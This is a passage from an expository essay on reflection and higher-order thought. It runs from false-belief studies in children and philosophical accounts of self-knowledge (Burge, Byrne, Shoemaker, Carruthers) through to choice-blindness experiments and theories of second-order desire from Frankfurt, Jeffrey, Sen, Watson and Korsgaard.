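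For most everyday purposes a registration does as well as a belief. If Maxi last encountered his chocolate in the cupboard, he will go there. But a registration can't capture how someone thinks of an object, so it couldn't show that Oedipus doesn't think of Jocasta as his mother. Apperly and Butterfill therefore predict that the quick system will fail when a character's action depends on whether they realise that two appearances belong to one object. Tests of this prediction have produced conflicting results. In 2013 Jason Low and Joseph Watts reported that the eye movements of children and adults correctly anticipated actions based on a false belief about location, but not actions based on a false belief about identity. But Scott and Baillargeon reported that 18-month-olds can follow a false belief about which of two toy penguins an actor is looking at.

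If Apperly and Butterfill are right, infants who pass looking-time tasks may not have meta-representation in the strict sense. They could record that Maxi last encountered his chocolate in the cupboard by representing only the boy, the chocolate and the cupboard. This is a first-order explanation of behaviour that seems to require meta-representation, and it would also explain why a young three-year-old sometimes looks at the right place while naming the wrong one. But the proposal concerns other people's minds, and a registration would be little use to Anna. She has to ask whether her belief about the water is well founded, and a record of what she last encountered where can't be well or badly founded.

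### Reasoning from premises that someone else supplies

The four-year-olds in the kitten experiment could say what Sally believed but couldn't reason from it. A computer program could have the opposite limitation. Suppose someone tells it that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, that she wants it, and that people look for things where they believe them to be. The program concludes that she will look in the basket. It reasons correctly from a second-order premise, but it needn't be able to find out what anybody believes, and the same form of inference would work on premises about any other subject. Its success is therefore evidence for the later steps of reflection but not for the first. The same is true of a language model whose prompt states what the model believes and why.

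In the standard false-belief task, the child has to work out the premise, Maxi's belief, from what Maxi saw. But the studies that Wellman and colleagues pooled include 44 conditions in which the experimenter stated the belief outright or showed it in a picture. Supplying the premise nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer, but the youngest children still only reached chance.

In a 1993 study, Cookie Monster says, "I think my cookie is in the red box", and the experimenter immediately asks where he thinks it is. Children of 30 and 36 months were right more than 85 per cent of the time, far above what other studies found at that age. Wellman and colleagues point out that the children only had to repeat what they had just heard. In another study, a child knows that a hidden cup is blue and hears a woman called Ellie say she thinks it is white. Three-year-olds tended to say that Ellie thinks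 it is blue. These errors are more informative than the successes, because a child who merely repeated Ellie's words would have been right. The children had the second-order premise that Ellie thinks the cup is white, but their own knowledge of the cup displaced it. Leslie would say that they failed to inhibit the default, and Perner that they didn't understand what it means to think something false.

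Adults can reason from such premises, but they often get them from other people. If Anna's husband says, "You only believe the water is safe because of that laboratory", she can work out for herself whether to keep believing it. Her reasoning would be just as good if the well were a stranger's. But his remark doesn't give her the ability to notice for herself what she believes and why. If she always depended on him for that, she might reason without error but would revise only the beliefs he mentioned.

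## Reflecting on one's own judgements

When Anna stops trusting her well, she may first notice that she believes the water is safe and then ask what supports that belief. But she might reach the same decision by thinking only about the water and the laboratory. Philosophers disagree about whether a person has to represent a judgement to reassess it, and about how people find out what they believe. Psychologists have shown that people can be badly wrong about why they made a choice.

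### Burge's argument from critical reasoning

In a 1996 paper, "Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge", Tyler Burge argues that people must be able to know their own beliefs because they reason critically. Sorgiovanni (2019), in *The Agential Point of View*, reconstructs the later steps of the argument, which as a whole runs roughly like this:

1. People sometimes reason critically about their own beliefs. They assess their reasons as reasons, and keep or drop the beliefs accordingly.
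2. To do this, a person has to make judgements about what she believes and why.
3. If she had no right to rely on those judgements, reviewing her beliefs couldn't make her thinking more reasonable.
4. Reviewing them does make it more reasonable, so she has that right.
5. When she reasonably concludes that one of her beliefs is unfounded, this immediately gives her a reason to change it.
6. That wouldn't follow if she knew her beliefs only by observing herself, because an observer can be reasonable and still mistaken about what somebody believes.
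7. So she has some way of knowing her beliefs that isn't observation.

Burge calls the right in the fourth step an entitlement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that someone can have an entitlement without understanding it or being able to defend it. A child is entitled to trust her eyes in this way.

The fifth and sixth steps are easier to see with two people. Suppose Anna decides that her neighbour has no good reason to believe his well is clean. But she may have misread him. Perhaps he never believed it and drinks bottled water. In that case, her conclusion gives him no reason to change his mind, however careful she was. If Anna knew her own beliefs only by watching herself, she could be wrong about them in the same way.

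Brie Gertler objects that self-observation would be enough. A juror might realise that the evidence against the defendant is weak and at once stop believing in the defendant's guilt. Gertler thinks what matters is how the realisation affects the belief, and the effect could be just as direct if the juror had discovered the belief by noticing how he scowled at the defendant. Sorgiovanni replies that a direct effect isn't enough. The juror's conclusion must also make it unreasonable for him to go on as before, and it may not if he was wrong about what he believed.

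Yet Sorgiovanni also describes a man who works out from his own behaviour that he believes someone has wronged him, can't find any grounds for the belief, and concludes that it is unreasonable. Sorgiovanni accepts that this is critical reasoning, so he reads the fifth step as following from a norm for reasoning about oneself, not as a condition that every instance of it must meet. Even so, the norm applies only if the judgements about one's beliefs could not be both reasonable and false, which is a high standard. People seem able to reflect if they are usually right about their beliefs, and observation might be enough to make them usually right.

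### Reassessing the evidence without thinking about beliefs

Christopher Peacocke, replying to Burge in the same year, attacked the second step. In his example, you come home, see no car in the driveway, and conclude that your spouse is still out. Then you remember something was wrong with the brakes. Your spouse may have left the car at a garage and come home by public transport, so the empty driveway is no longer good evidence, and you suspend your conclusion. You have reassessed both the evidence and what you took it to show, but you have thought only about your spouse, the car, and what the car's absence indicates. Peacocke calls this second-tier thought. It concerns which things support which others and doesn't require thought about what you believe.

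Anna could reason like this too. The laboratory invented results, so the clean result is no evidence about her well. Nothing else shows that the water is safe, so it may not be, and the baby shouldn't drink it. This explains what looked like reflection in first-order terms, since she never has to think "I believe that the water is safe".

Burge answers that a critical reasoner has to apply her standards to her own commitments as well as to arguments in the abstract. In one sense Peacocke's thinker does this, since she changes her mind when the evidence no longer supports her view. But she does so only by going back over the subject matter and seeing what still follows. She can't ask which of her opinions she holds on bad grounds.

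A person can also doubt her own ability to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her dials and maps that she has enough fuel. The evidence strongly supports her conclusion. Then she checks her altitude and realises that she is at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get them right only half the time.

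Aisha's altitude matters because she did the calculation at that altitude. It doesn't affect the accuracy of the dials or the fuel the route requires. The figure on her notepad is a representation, and she has to know where it came from to see why she should distrust it, even though she might treat it like the reading of a faulty gauge. Peacocke therefore seems right that people can reassess a conclusion without representing their own belief in it. Burge's second step is more plausible for a case like Aisha's, where the evidence is fine and the doubt is about the thinker.

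### Answering a question about oneself by looking at the world

A person may not have to look inward to find out what she believes. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1982 that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about armies and alliances, just as you would if they asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency method because you look through the belief to what it is about.

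Alex Byrne turns the method into a rule of inference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) sets out:

p, therefore I believe that p.

Inferring "I believe that it is raining" from "it is raining" is logically invalid, since many things are true that nobody believes. But the inference rarely leads to a false conclusion. People don't reason from a premise unless they believe it, so if Anna starts from "it is raining", she believes that it is raining, and her conclusion that she believes it is true even if the sky is clear. The rule works only for one's own beliefs, so Anna can't safely use it to conclude that her neighbour believes it is raining.

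Richard Moran defends the same method for a different reason. He thinks that when a rational person says what she believes, she expresses a commitment to its truth. She can answer the question of what she believes by weighing the evidence because it is up to her to make up her mind in line with it. Gertler notes in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* that Moran is mainly interested in this authority over our beliefs, and less in how we get access to them.

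On Byrne's version, the premise is about the weather, and only the conclusion is a second-order representation. A computer could follow something like his rule by adding "I believe that" to the start of every sentence it prints. An experimenter could similarly relabel the outputs of the sentiment readout that Singh and colleagues describe. Whether Anna's conclusion differs from the computer's depends on whether she can use it as a thought about a belief, for example by reflecting that the belief could be false or that her neighbour doesn't share it.

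The method can also produce a new belief instead of revealing an existing one. Someone who has never thought about the chance of a world war may form an opinion while considering it, and so won't learn what she believed when she was asked. She can't avoid this by deciding to draw no new conclusions, because she would already need to know which conclusions were old. The method doesn't help with past beliefs either. A child who used it to say what she had thought was in the Smarties tube would answer "pencils", as most three-year-olds do.

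Other critics doubt that Byrne's rule describes reasoning. Markos Valaris points out that genuine inferences also work from suppositions. If Anna supposes that it is snowing, she can infer that the roads will be slippery, but not that she believes it is snowing. Matthew Boyle objects that the step wouldn't seem reasonable to the person taking it, since the weather is no evidence about her mind. Byrne can reply that a method that reliably produces true beliefs may give knowledge even if it doesn't seem reasonable to the person using it. This reply is harder to extend to beliefs held with less than full confidence. If Anna thinks that it will probably rain, the rule has to start from a fact about the weather that involves probability, and it isn't obvious what that fact would be.

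The most serious difficulty is beliefs that people hold against the evidence, which are also the beliefs that most need revising. The woman described earlier sincerely thinks she believes that her colleague is reliable, yet she rechecks everything he does. Asked whether she believes it, she considers his record, finds it spotless, and says yes. If her rechecking shows what she really believes, the method has given her the wrong answer, and examining his record more carefully will only make her surer of it. Byrne could say that she has two conflicting beliefs and has correctly reported one of them. Moran could say that she has reported her commitment. In either case, she can discover her distrust only by noticing how she behaves.

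### Could a rational person be blind to her own beliefs?

On an old view that goes back at least to John Locke, people know their own minds through something like a sense. David Armstrong, a modern defender of the view, describes a "self-scanning process" that takes mental states as input and produces beliefs about them. Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1994 that this can't be right. People can lose a sense, such as sight, and stay perfectly rational. If self-knowledge worked like a sense, a rational person could be "self-blind", able to think about beliefs in general but unable to recognise her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his reasons for thinking that nobody could be:

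1. A self-blind person could judge that it is snowing and also judge, from her own behaviour, that she doesn't believe it. She would then be prepared to think, "It's snowing, but I don't believe that it is", which is irrational.
2. She couldn't tell other people what she believed, so she couldn't cooperate with them.
3. She would be a stranger to herself. She might watch herself take an aspirin without grasping that she was in pain.
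4. A rational person who had the concepts of belief and pain wouldn't be in this position, so no such person could be self-blind.

Shoemaker concludes that, for a rational person with the concept of belief, believing that it is snowing partly consists in believing that she believes it. Her belief and her knowledge of it are therefore not two separate things that a scanner has to connect.

Amy Kind objects that the argument, even if it succeeds, doesn't show how people know their beliefs. Every animal that survives needs oxygen, but this doesn't settle whether it has lungs or gills. Similarly, every rational person may need self-knowledge and get it from an inner sense. They could also get it by following Byrne's rule and moving from "it's snowing" to "I believe it's snowing." Someone who does this will never conclude that it is snowing and she doesn't believe it, and she can tell others what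 she thinks. Her belief about the snow and her belief about herself could still be separate states, linked only by a habit of inference.

It is also unclear how far the argument applies to actual people. Hilary Kornblith and Quassim Cassam doubt that people meet the standard of rationality such arguments require. The woman who rechecks her colleague's work isn't self-blind in general, but she has at least one attitude that she can recognise only as another person would.

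### Carruthers on interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers thinks that people are in her position much more often than they suppose. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that we have no special faculty for detecting our own judgements, only a single mindreading system that evolved to help people understand one another and that they later began to use on themselves. The system interprets sensory information using what the person knows about the situation, and attributes beliefs and other attitudes on that basis.

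Carruthers says we know more about ourselves than about others, mainly because the system that interprets thoughts has more evidence about our own. Anna can hear only what her neighbour says aloud, but she also has access to her own mental images and silent speech. Suppose the words "that lab was fine" run through her head. They might express a judgement, a hope, or a memory of something her husband said. On Carruthers's account, the system interprets them so quickly that Anna doesn't notice any interpretation and seems to know directly what she thinks.

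Carruthers allows that people can recognise sensations from the sensory information itself, so his claim that we know our own minds by interpreting ourselves mainly concerns attitudes such as belief. The claim fits the finding that children come to understand their own past false beliefs at roughly the same age as other people's. But the finding can't show whether a child needs to interpret herself to know what she believes now.

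Moran and Boyle object that a person who had to interpret herself would be alienated from her own beliefs. *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* quotes Boyle's reaction to an expert who infers from her own judgement that she must believe a world war is coming: "I should demand to speak to the believer herself, not just to her biographer". The objection is fair against someone who treats her opinion as a curious fact about herself and takes no responsibility for it. But on Carruthers's account, a person interprets herself without noticing, and she can still stand by the belief she attributes to herself. A better test of his account is whether people misread themselves when the available information is misleading.

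### Stockings, job applicants and faces

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In its best-known study, passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, apparently because of its position. When the experimenters asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

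The same paper discusses a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that compared people's reports about themselves with outsiders' guesses. Students read a job application from a woman called Jill and rated her on qualities such as likeability and intelligence. The experimenters varied details in the file, such as whether Jill was attractive or had spilled coffee during an interview. The students then said how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Other students, who had not read a file, guessed how much such details would influence someone. The two sets of answers were very similar. Neither matched the real influences for most of the qualities, though both were accurate for intelligence.

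Nisbett and Wilson infer that people explain their judgements as an outsider would, using general theories about what usually causes what. The students did no better than people who had never seen the file, which is good evidence against privileged access to the causes of one's judgements. It is much weaker evidence against privileged access to the judgements themselves. A shopper who says that the last pair felt softest may be right that it seemed softest to her, and wrong only about why. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-examination of the stocking study, likewise argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. Wilson conceded in 2002 that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes are conscious.

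The stocking study also can't show which individuals were wrong. With four pairs to choose from, some people who took the right-most pair would have chosen the same pair in any position, so they were correct to deny that position mattered. In Sweden, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual errors.

Researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them a picture and asked why they had preferred it. On three of these trials, he used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked to choose. The researchers also used two sets of faces, one more alike than the other.

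| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Switched trials | 354 |
| Switches that participants noticed at once | 46 (13%) |
| Noticed at once with unlimited time and dissimilar faces | at most 27% |
| Noticed at once or reported in the interview afterwards | at most 26% of all switches |

People noticed more switches when they could take their time, but the similarity of the faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. It also occurred when experimenters secretly swapped jams or teas that shoppers had just sampled, and the shoppers caught no more than a third of the swaps. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the later interviews ruled out the explanation that participants had noticed the switches but were too polite or embarrassed to say so.

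The participants' reasons are more revealing than the detection rates. Some praised a feature that only the substituted face had, much as someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. That feature can't have led to the choice. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving an explanation without realising that one has made it up. Other participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, such as liking her smile when the face in front of them was solemn, so they kept at least some memory of the original choice. Raters who didn't know which choices had been switched found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between the reasons for switched and unswitched choices.

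*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. The method shows that people can't tell whether an explanation is true from how confident and natural it feels. People's explanations for unswitched choices sounded like their explanations for switched ones, but this doesn't show that they usually confabulate, since true and invented explanations may well sound alike.

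Carruthers's account fits these results well. The participants had misleading information about what they had chosen, and they interpreted themselves accordingly. But someone who believes in an inner sense can explain the results too. Perhaps the participants knew why they preferred a face while they were choosing it, then forgot, and inferred a reason from the picture in their hand. They may also have been right about their current opinion, having come to like the face they were holding. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter would need to mislead people about a judgement while they were still making it.

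The findings matter for Burge's argument because critical reasoning requires people to know why they believe things as well as what they believe. Anna could know that she believes the water is safe but be wrong that the laboratory's result is her reason. If her real reason is that the water has always tasted good, she may carefully examine the result, reject it, and remain as confident as before.

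### Kornblith's doubts about reflection

In *On Reflection* (2012), Kornblith uses findings like these to argue that philosophers expect too much of reflection. Because people form many beliefs without thinking, and some of these are false, philosophers recommend that people check their beliefs. But to check a belief, a person has to form further beliefs about what she thinks, what her reasons are, and how good they are. The processes that produce those beliefs are fallible too. Someone who confabulates a good reason for a bad belief will only become more confident in it.

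He adds that the demand for checking leads to a regress. Suppose a person may not rely on any belief until she has reflected on it and approved it. Her approval is itself a belief, or at least depends on one, so she has to reflect on that as well, and so on without end. If she may stop at some point and rely on a belief she hasn't checked, it is unclear why she couldn't have done so at the start.

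The regress defeats the view that every belief needs reflective approval, but people can benefit from reflection without needing it for every belief. Burge's notion of entitlement also offers a way to stop the regress. If Anna is entitled to rely on her judgement that she believes the water is safe, she doesn't first have to justify that judgement by reflecting again. She can still question it later if she finds a reason to.

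Kornblith's point about fallibility needs a different answer, because a second fallible process can improve on the results of a first. Suppose a person has 100 beliefs, of which 80 are true. She reflects on all of them and rejects 12 of the 20 false ones, but also 8 of the 80 true ones. She is left with 72 true beliefs and 8 false ones, so the proportion that are true has risen from 80 to 90 per cent. But if she is no more likely to reject false beliefs than true ones, and rejects a tenth of each, she keeps 72 true beliefs and 18 false ones, and the proportion stays at 80 per cent.

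Reflection therefore helps only if people can use it to tell their good beliefs from their bad ones, which is hard if they repeat the original mistake. Aisha would gain little by checking her sums at the same altitude, because she would still be short of oxygen. She would do better to read the figures over the radio to someone on the ground.

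## Reflecting on one's own desires

When Anna examines her belief about the well, she can compare it with the evidence, because a belief ought to be true. Desires are harder to check. Her husband Ben smokes and wishes he didn't want to. His craving for a cigarette can't be false, so if he thinks it a bad desire to have or to act on, he must be comparing it with something other than the facts, such as another desire, his view of what is worth doing, or his idea of the sort of person he is. Philosophers disagree about which of these could settle whether the desire is bad.

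### Frankfurt's three addicts

Most of the debate goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which the philosopher Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt uses four terms:

- A **first-order desire** is a desire to do something or not to do it, such as Ben's desire to smoke.
- A person's **will** is the first-order desire that actually moves him to act, or would move him if he acted.
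- A **second-order desire** is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire.
- A **second-order volition** is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

To explain the difference between second-order desires and second-order volitions, Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts. The doctor thinks he could help his patients more if he knew how it felt to crave the drug, so he wants to crave it. But he doesn't want to take the drug, and he may arrange things so that he can't. His wish to crave it is a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, and he may not yet have any craving at all. Ben, by contrast, must already have some desire to abstain before he can want that desire to be the one that moves him.

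Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same physical addiction. All of them take the drug whenever the craving comes.

| Addict | What he wants | Why his will isn't free |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to move him | The craving moves him against his second-order volition |
| Willing | He wants the drug and is delighted that this desire moves him; if it faded, he would try to renew it | The craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to |
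| Wanton | He wants the drug, and may also want to refrain, but doesn't care which desire moves him | He has no second-order volition for his will to match |

Frankfurt holds that a person has free will if he is free to have the will he wants. The willing addict has the will he wants but lacks free will, because he isn't free to have any other. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan notes that readers often take Frankfurt to think that harmony between the levels of desire is enough for free will. Frankfurt does think that the willing addict takes the drug freely, and may be morally responsible for it, because he has made the craving his own.

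A wanton can still work out how to get what he wants and wait for the right moment. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks that adults sometimes act as wantons too. Greenspan's cat, Rambo, sometimes comes when she calls, sometimes only moves his tail, and sometimes ignores her. She accepts that he decides, and even that he has reasons, such as not wanting his claws clipped. But she doubts that he has any preference about which motives he acts on. Frankfurt regards second-order volitions as essential to being a person, a claim that also matters in debates about moral status.

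### Representing, evaluating and wanting to be moved

The unwilling addict represents his craving, thinks badly of it, and wants a different desire to move him to act. Frankfurt's account combines these three things, but they don't always occur together.

An addict knows that he will crave the drug by Saturday and that his dealer goes away at weekends, so he buys some on Friday. He has represented a future desire of his own and used it in a plan without asking whether it is a good desire to have. He could be a wanton by Frankfurt's definition. Frankfurt says a wanton may lack the capacity to reflect or may be indifferent to evaluating his own desires, and someone who is indifferent can still represent them. A sceptic could say that this addict has only learned to buy on Fridays, but that would be less convincing if he also bought extra before a stressful week because he expected the craving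 to be worse. So a creature could apparently represent its desires without evaluating them or caring which of them moved it to act.

People can also evaluate a desire without wanting to act on it. A tenant may think his desire to shout at his landlord is justified, and still not want it to move him, because he would lose his flat. Conversely, people can want a desire to move them without having evaluated it. Frankfurt says that second-order volitions express evaluations "only in the sense that they are preferences", and that someone can form them capriciously. A man who tossed a coin to decide which of two desires should move him would have a second-order volition but no opinion of either desire's merits.

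Wanting to be rid of a desire is different from wanting not to act on it. Greenspan, a former smoker, recalls that smoking cigarettes bothered her but wanting them didn't. It would have been good enough for her to quit smoking and still have the desire.

Frankfurt concedes in a footnote that creatures with second-order desires but no second-order volitions would differ significantly from other animals, and that his refusal to call them persons is "somewhat arbitrary".

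### Jeffrey's preferences among preferences

Frankfurt's terms describe which desire a person backs, but not how strongly. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on decision theory, found a way to put numbers on such conflicts in "Preference among Preferences", published in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). He treats "Ben prefers smoking to abstaining" as a proposition like any other. It can be true or false, it has a probability, and Ben can be glad or sorry that it is true. He can therefore have preferences about it. If S stands for smoking and A for abstaining, Ben's situation is:

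S pref A, but (A pref S) pref (S pref A)

In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the cases in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities:

des(X) = Σ (probability × desirability) / Σ probability, over the cases in which X is true

The following numbers show how the conflict can arise. Each cell gives the desirability of a case, with its probability in brackets.

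| | Ben prefers smoking | Ben prefers abstaining | Average for the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben smokes | 5 (0.45) | 3 (0.02) | **4.9** |
| Ben abstains | 1 (0.45) | 8 (0.08) | **2.1** |
| Average for the column | **3.0** | **7.0** | |

The averages come from these calculations:

- Smoking: (0.45 × 5 + 0.02 × 3) / 0.47 = 2.31 / 0.47 ≈ 4.9
- Abstaining: (0.45 × 1 + 0.08 × 8) / 0.53 = 1.09 / 0.53 ≈ 2.1
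- Preferring smoking: (0.45 × 5 + 0.45 × 1) / 0.90 = 2.70 / 0.90 = 3.0
- Preferring abstaining: (0.02 × 3 + 0.08 × 8) / 0.10 = 0.70 / 0.10 = 7.0

Ben prefers smoking to abstaining, but he would prefer to have the opposite preference. These two preferences do not contradict each other. There are four possible cases, since Ben could smoke or abstain while preferring either one. His first preference compares these cases by what he does, and his second compares them by what he prefers.

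The conflict arises because Ben rates abstaining 8 if he does it gladly, but only 1 if he spends the evening longing for a cigarette. If he cared only about whether he smoked, and rated smoking 5 and abstaining 1 whatever he preferred, preferring smoking would still average 3.0, but preferring abstaining would average only 1.8. He would then be content to prefer smoking, since that preference makes him more likely to do what he rates higher. Ben can wish for a different preference because his preferences matter to him apart from what they lead him to do.

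On these numbers, Ben has a reason to change his preference but not to abstain tonight. If he can't change what he prefers, abstaining will probably be miserable. A pill that made him prefer abstaining would raise his prospects from 3.0 to 7.0, provided that it left the column averages as they are. Jeffrey's second-order preferences are therefore more like Frankfurt's second-order desires than Frankfurt's second-order volitions. The unwilling addict has a second-order volition because he wants his desire to refrain to move him now, however strong the craving.

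The calculation also requires Ben to be slightly unsure what he prefers. He gives a probability of 0.10 to preferring abstaining. If he were certain that he preferred smoking, that probability would be zero, and calculating the average for preferring abstaining would require dividing by zero. A little doubt is reasonable, since people can be wrong about their own attitudes, but it is odd that Ben needs it to wish he were different.

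### Sen's rankings of rankings

Also in 1974, the economist Amartya Sen proposed that people can rank whole orderings of preferences. He applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects must each decide whether to confess. Here are two ways a suspect might rank the outcomes.

| | Dilemma ordering | Assurance ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Only I confess | Neither of us confesses |
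| Second | Neither of us confesses | Only I confess |
| Third | We both confess | We both confess |
| Worst | Only the other confesses | Only the other confesses |

A suspect with the dilemma ordering does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If both have it, both confess, and each gets his third choice. If both acted on the assurance ordering and trusted each other, neither would confess, and each would get his second choice in the dilemma ordering. A suspect can therefore see that both would be better off with different preferences. Sen adds an ordering on which a suspect stays silent whatever the other does. Someone could rank that ordering first on moral grounds, the assurance ordering second, and the dilemma ordering last, even if his own preferences follow the dilemma ordering.

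Jeffrey derives Ben's second-order preference, his preference about what to prefer, from how much Ben already likes each case. Sen instead ranks preference orderings, and the ranking can reflect a moral standard that conflicts with everything a person now wants. But it shows only which ordering is better, not by how much, so the suspect can't use it to judge how much effort switching to a better ordering would be worth.

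The suspects also don't need to acquire the assurance ordering, since they would do just as well by acting as if they had it. The economic model in *Preference over preferences* defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. This definition makes second-order preferences easier to connect with choices, but it leaves out Ben's wish to stop craving cigarettes.

### Watson's objection

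Both models allow a person's second-order preferences to conflict with his first-order ones, but neither explains why the second-order ones should count for more. Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict identifies with his desire to refrain because he has a second-order volition in its favour. This is why the addict can say the craving moves him against his will, although it is his own.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks whether somebody could be a wanton about his second-order desires too. Ben might want his craving not to move him, and also want to be an easygoing man who follows his cravings without fuss. These are both second-order desires, and he might not care which prevails. Watson's objection runs roughly like this:

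1. Ben has both a craving and a desire that it not move him.
2. If merely having a desire were enough to identify with it, he would identify with the craving as well.
3. So if he identifies only with the second-order desire, something else must make the difference.
4. Its being about another desire can't make the difference, because he might be as indifferent to it as a wanton is to his cravings.
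5. A third-order desire in its favour wouldn't help, because he might be indifferent to that too, and so on without end.

In Watson's view, adding second-order volitions to a conflict of desires is "just to increase the number of contenders". The regress of higher-order volitions has the same structure as the one Kornblith describes for checking beliefs.

Frankfurt's own example of the doctor supports Watson's fourth step. The doctor has a second-order desire to crave the drug and a first-order desire not to take it, yet nobody would conclude that he identifies more with the craving than with staying sober. Frankfurt could answer that only second-order volitions count. But the man who tossed a coin has a second-order volition, and it seems no more his own than the desires he was choosing between.

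### Decisive commitment and wholeheartedness

Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He describes a person who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he also wants to have *that* want, he can properly say that the question doesn't arise. His commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so he doesn't need to consider each one separately.

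Watson calls this arbitrary, since committing oneself decisively seems to mean only refusing to go any higher. Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, argues that people can't just decide whether any questions remain. If Ben hasn't resolved his doubts, they remain however decisive he feels, and the desire he stopped at gains no authority because he lacked the stamina to reflect further.

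Frankfurt later compared decisive commitment to checking a sum. A person who has added up a bill several times may stop, without being arbitrary, once she is confident that another check would give the same total. This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but her confidence is about the bill's correct total, and it is less clear what Ben is confident about. If he is confident that he would still back abstaining after more thought, this explains why he stops, but not why his later opinion should settle the matter. If he is confident that abstaining is better, then his judgement about smoking, rather than his hierarchy of desires, ends the regress.

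In his later essays, as Greenspan explains them, Frankfurt relies on wholeheartedness, or having no unresolved conflict among one's higher-level desires, though the craving may still conflict with them. Wholeheartedness answers Piper's point better than a decision does, because Ben can't make himself wholehearted just by saying so. But conflict can also disappear for bad reasons. Greenspan considers a smoker who comes to see herself as a smoker by temperament and blocks out what is bad about the habit. She may be at peace with it only because she has deluded herself. Watson, in his introduction to *Free Will*, gives the example of the citizens in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose second-order volitions may be perfectly effective even though their society has conditioned them to want the lives it planned for them.

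Frankfurt accepts much of this. He says that if somebody deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the account is for. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, observe that some philosophers ask what makes a desire a person's own in order to explain freedom, and others in order to explain what it is to value something. Wholeheartedness plausibly explains which of his desires a person sides with. But a wholehearted person can be wrong about what is worth doing, so his wholeheartedness doesn't show that he has good reason to side with those desires.

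If the aim is only to decide which actions belong to a person, she may not need to have actually reflected on her motives. In *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability*, Gorman proposes that the mental process behind an action need only dispose the person to approve of her motive, at least slightly, if she reflected on it. She could meet this condition without having any second-order desire when she acts.

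### Wanting and valuing

Watson instead distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. He imagines a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in doing it, not even value that other considerations outweigh.

The difference between wanting something and valuing it also appears with lasting desires. A man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil wants sex but doesn't value it, so he sees no loss in refusing them. Another man, who chooses celibacy because he expects it to be more fulfilling, may still value sex and count giving it up as a real loss.

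For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would say make up a good and defensible life, if he were calm and not deceiving himself. Together with his factual beliefs, these values lead him to judge what he should do. But appetites, emotions and attitudes left over from his upbringing can also motivate him. When they make him act against his judgement, as with the unwilling addict, his action is unfree.

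On this account, evaluation usually begins with actions. Ben asks whether smoking is worth the damage to his lungs and decides that it isn't. That gives him a reason to want to be moved by his desire to abstain, so he may well form a second-order volition. But the volition follows from his judgement about smoking and doesn't give that judgement its authority. He could reach the same judgement without thinking about his desires, as the thinker in Peacocke's example reassesses the empty driveway without thinking about her beliefs. So a creature might evaluate its actions without representing its own desires, and a struggle against temptation isn't by itself evidence of a second-order representation.

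Ben does have to think about his desires when they threaten to distort his judgement. Watson notes that a desire can temporarily influence what seem to be a person's values. After two glasses of wine, with a packet on the table, Ben may sincerely think that one cigarette would do him good. If he knows this about himself, he can ask Anna beforehand to hide the packet. He would be asking because of how his craving will affect his thinking, and he can't take that into account by considering only what cigarettes do to lungs. Aisha similarly has to consider what the altitude is doing to her reasoning.

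Values also give Watson a way to end the regress. Ben can reject one of his values only by relying on others, so he can't step back from all of them at once and still have a standpoint to judge from. But people can acquire their values by indoctrination as easily as their desires, and Watson concedes in a footnote to his 1982 introduction that this problem affects his own essay as well as Frankfurt's. In his essay, he describes a person brought up to avoid divorce no matter what, who still feels the aversion even though she sees no reason to stay married. He concludes that the aversion isn't one of her values, but a more thorough upbringing might also have shaped what she regards as a good reason.

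### Korsgaard on reflective endorsement

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) thinks that reflection both creates the problem of authority and solves it. An animal's desire, as she describes it, is its will. But a person can gain some distance from a desire by attending to it, and can ask whether it is really a reason to act. In Korsgaard's view, the word "reason" refers to "a kind of reflective success", so a desire gives a person a reason if she endorses it when she reflects.

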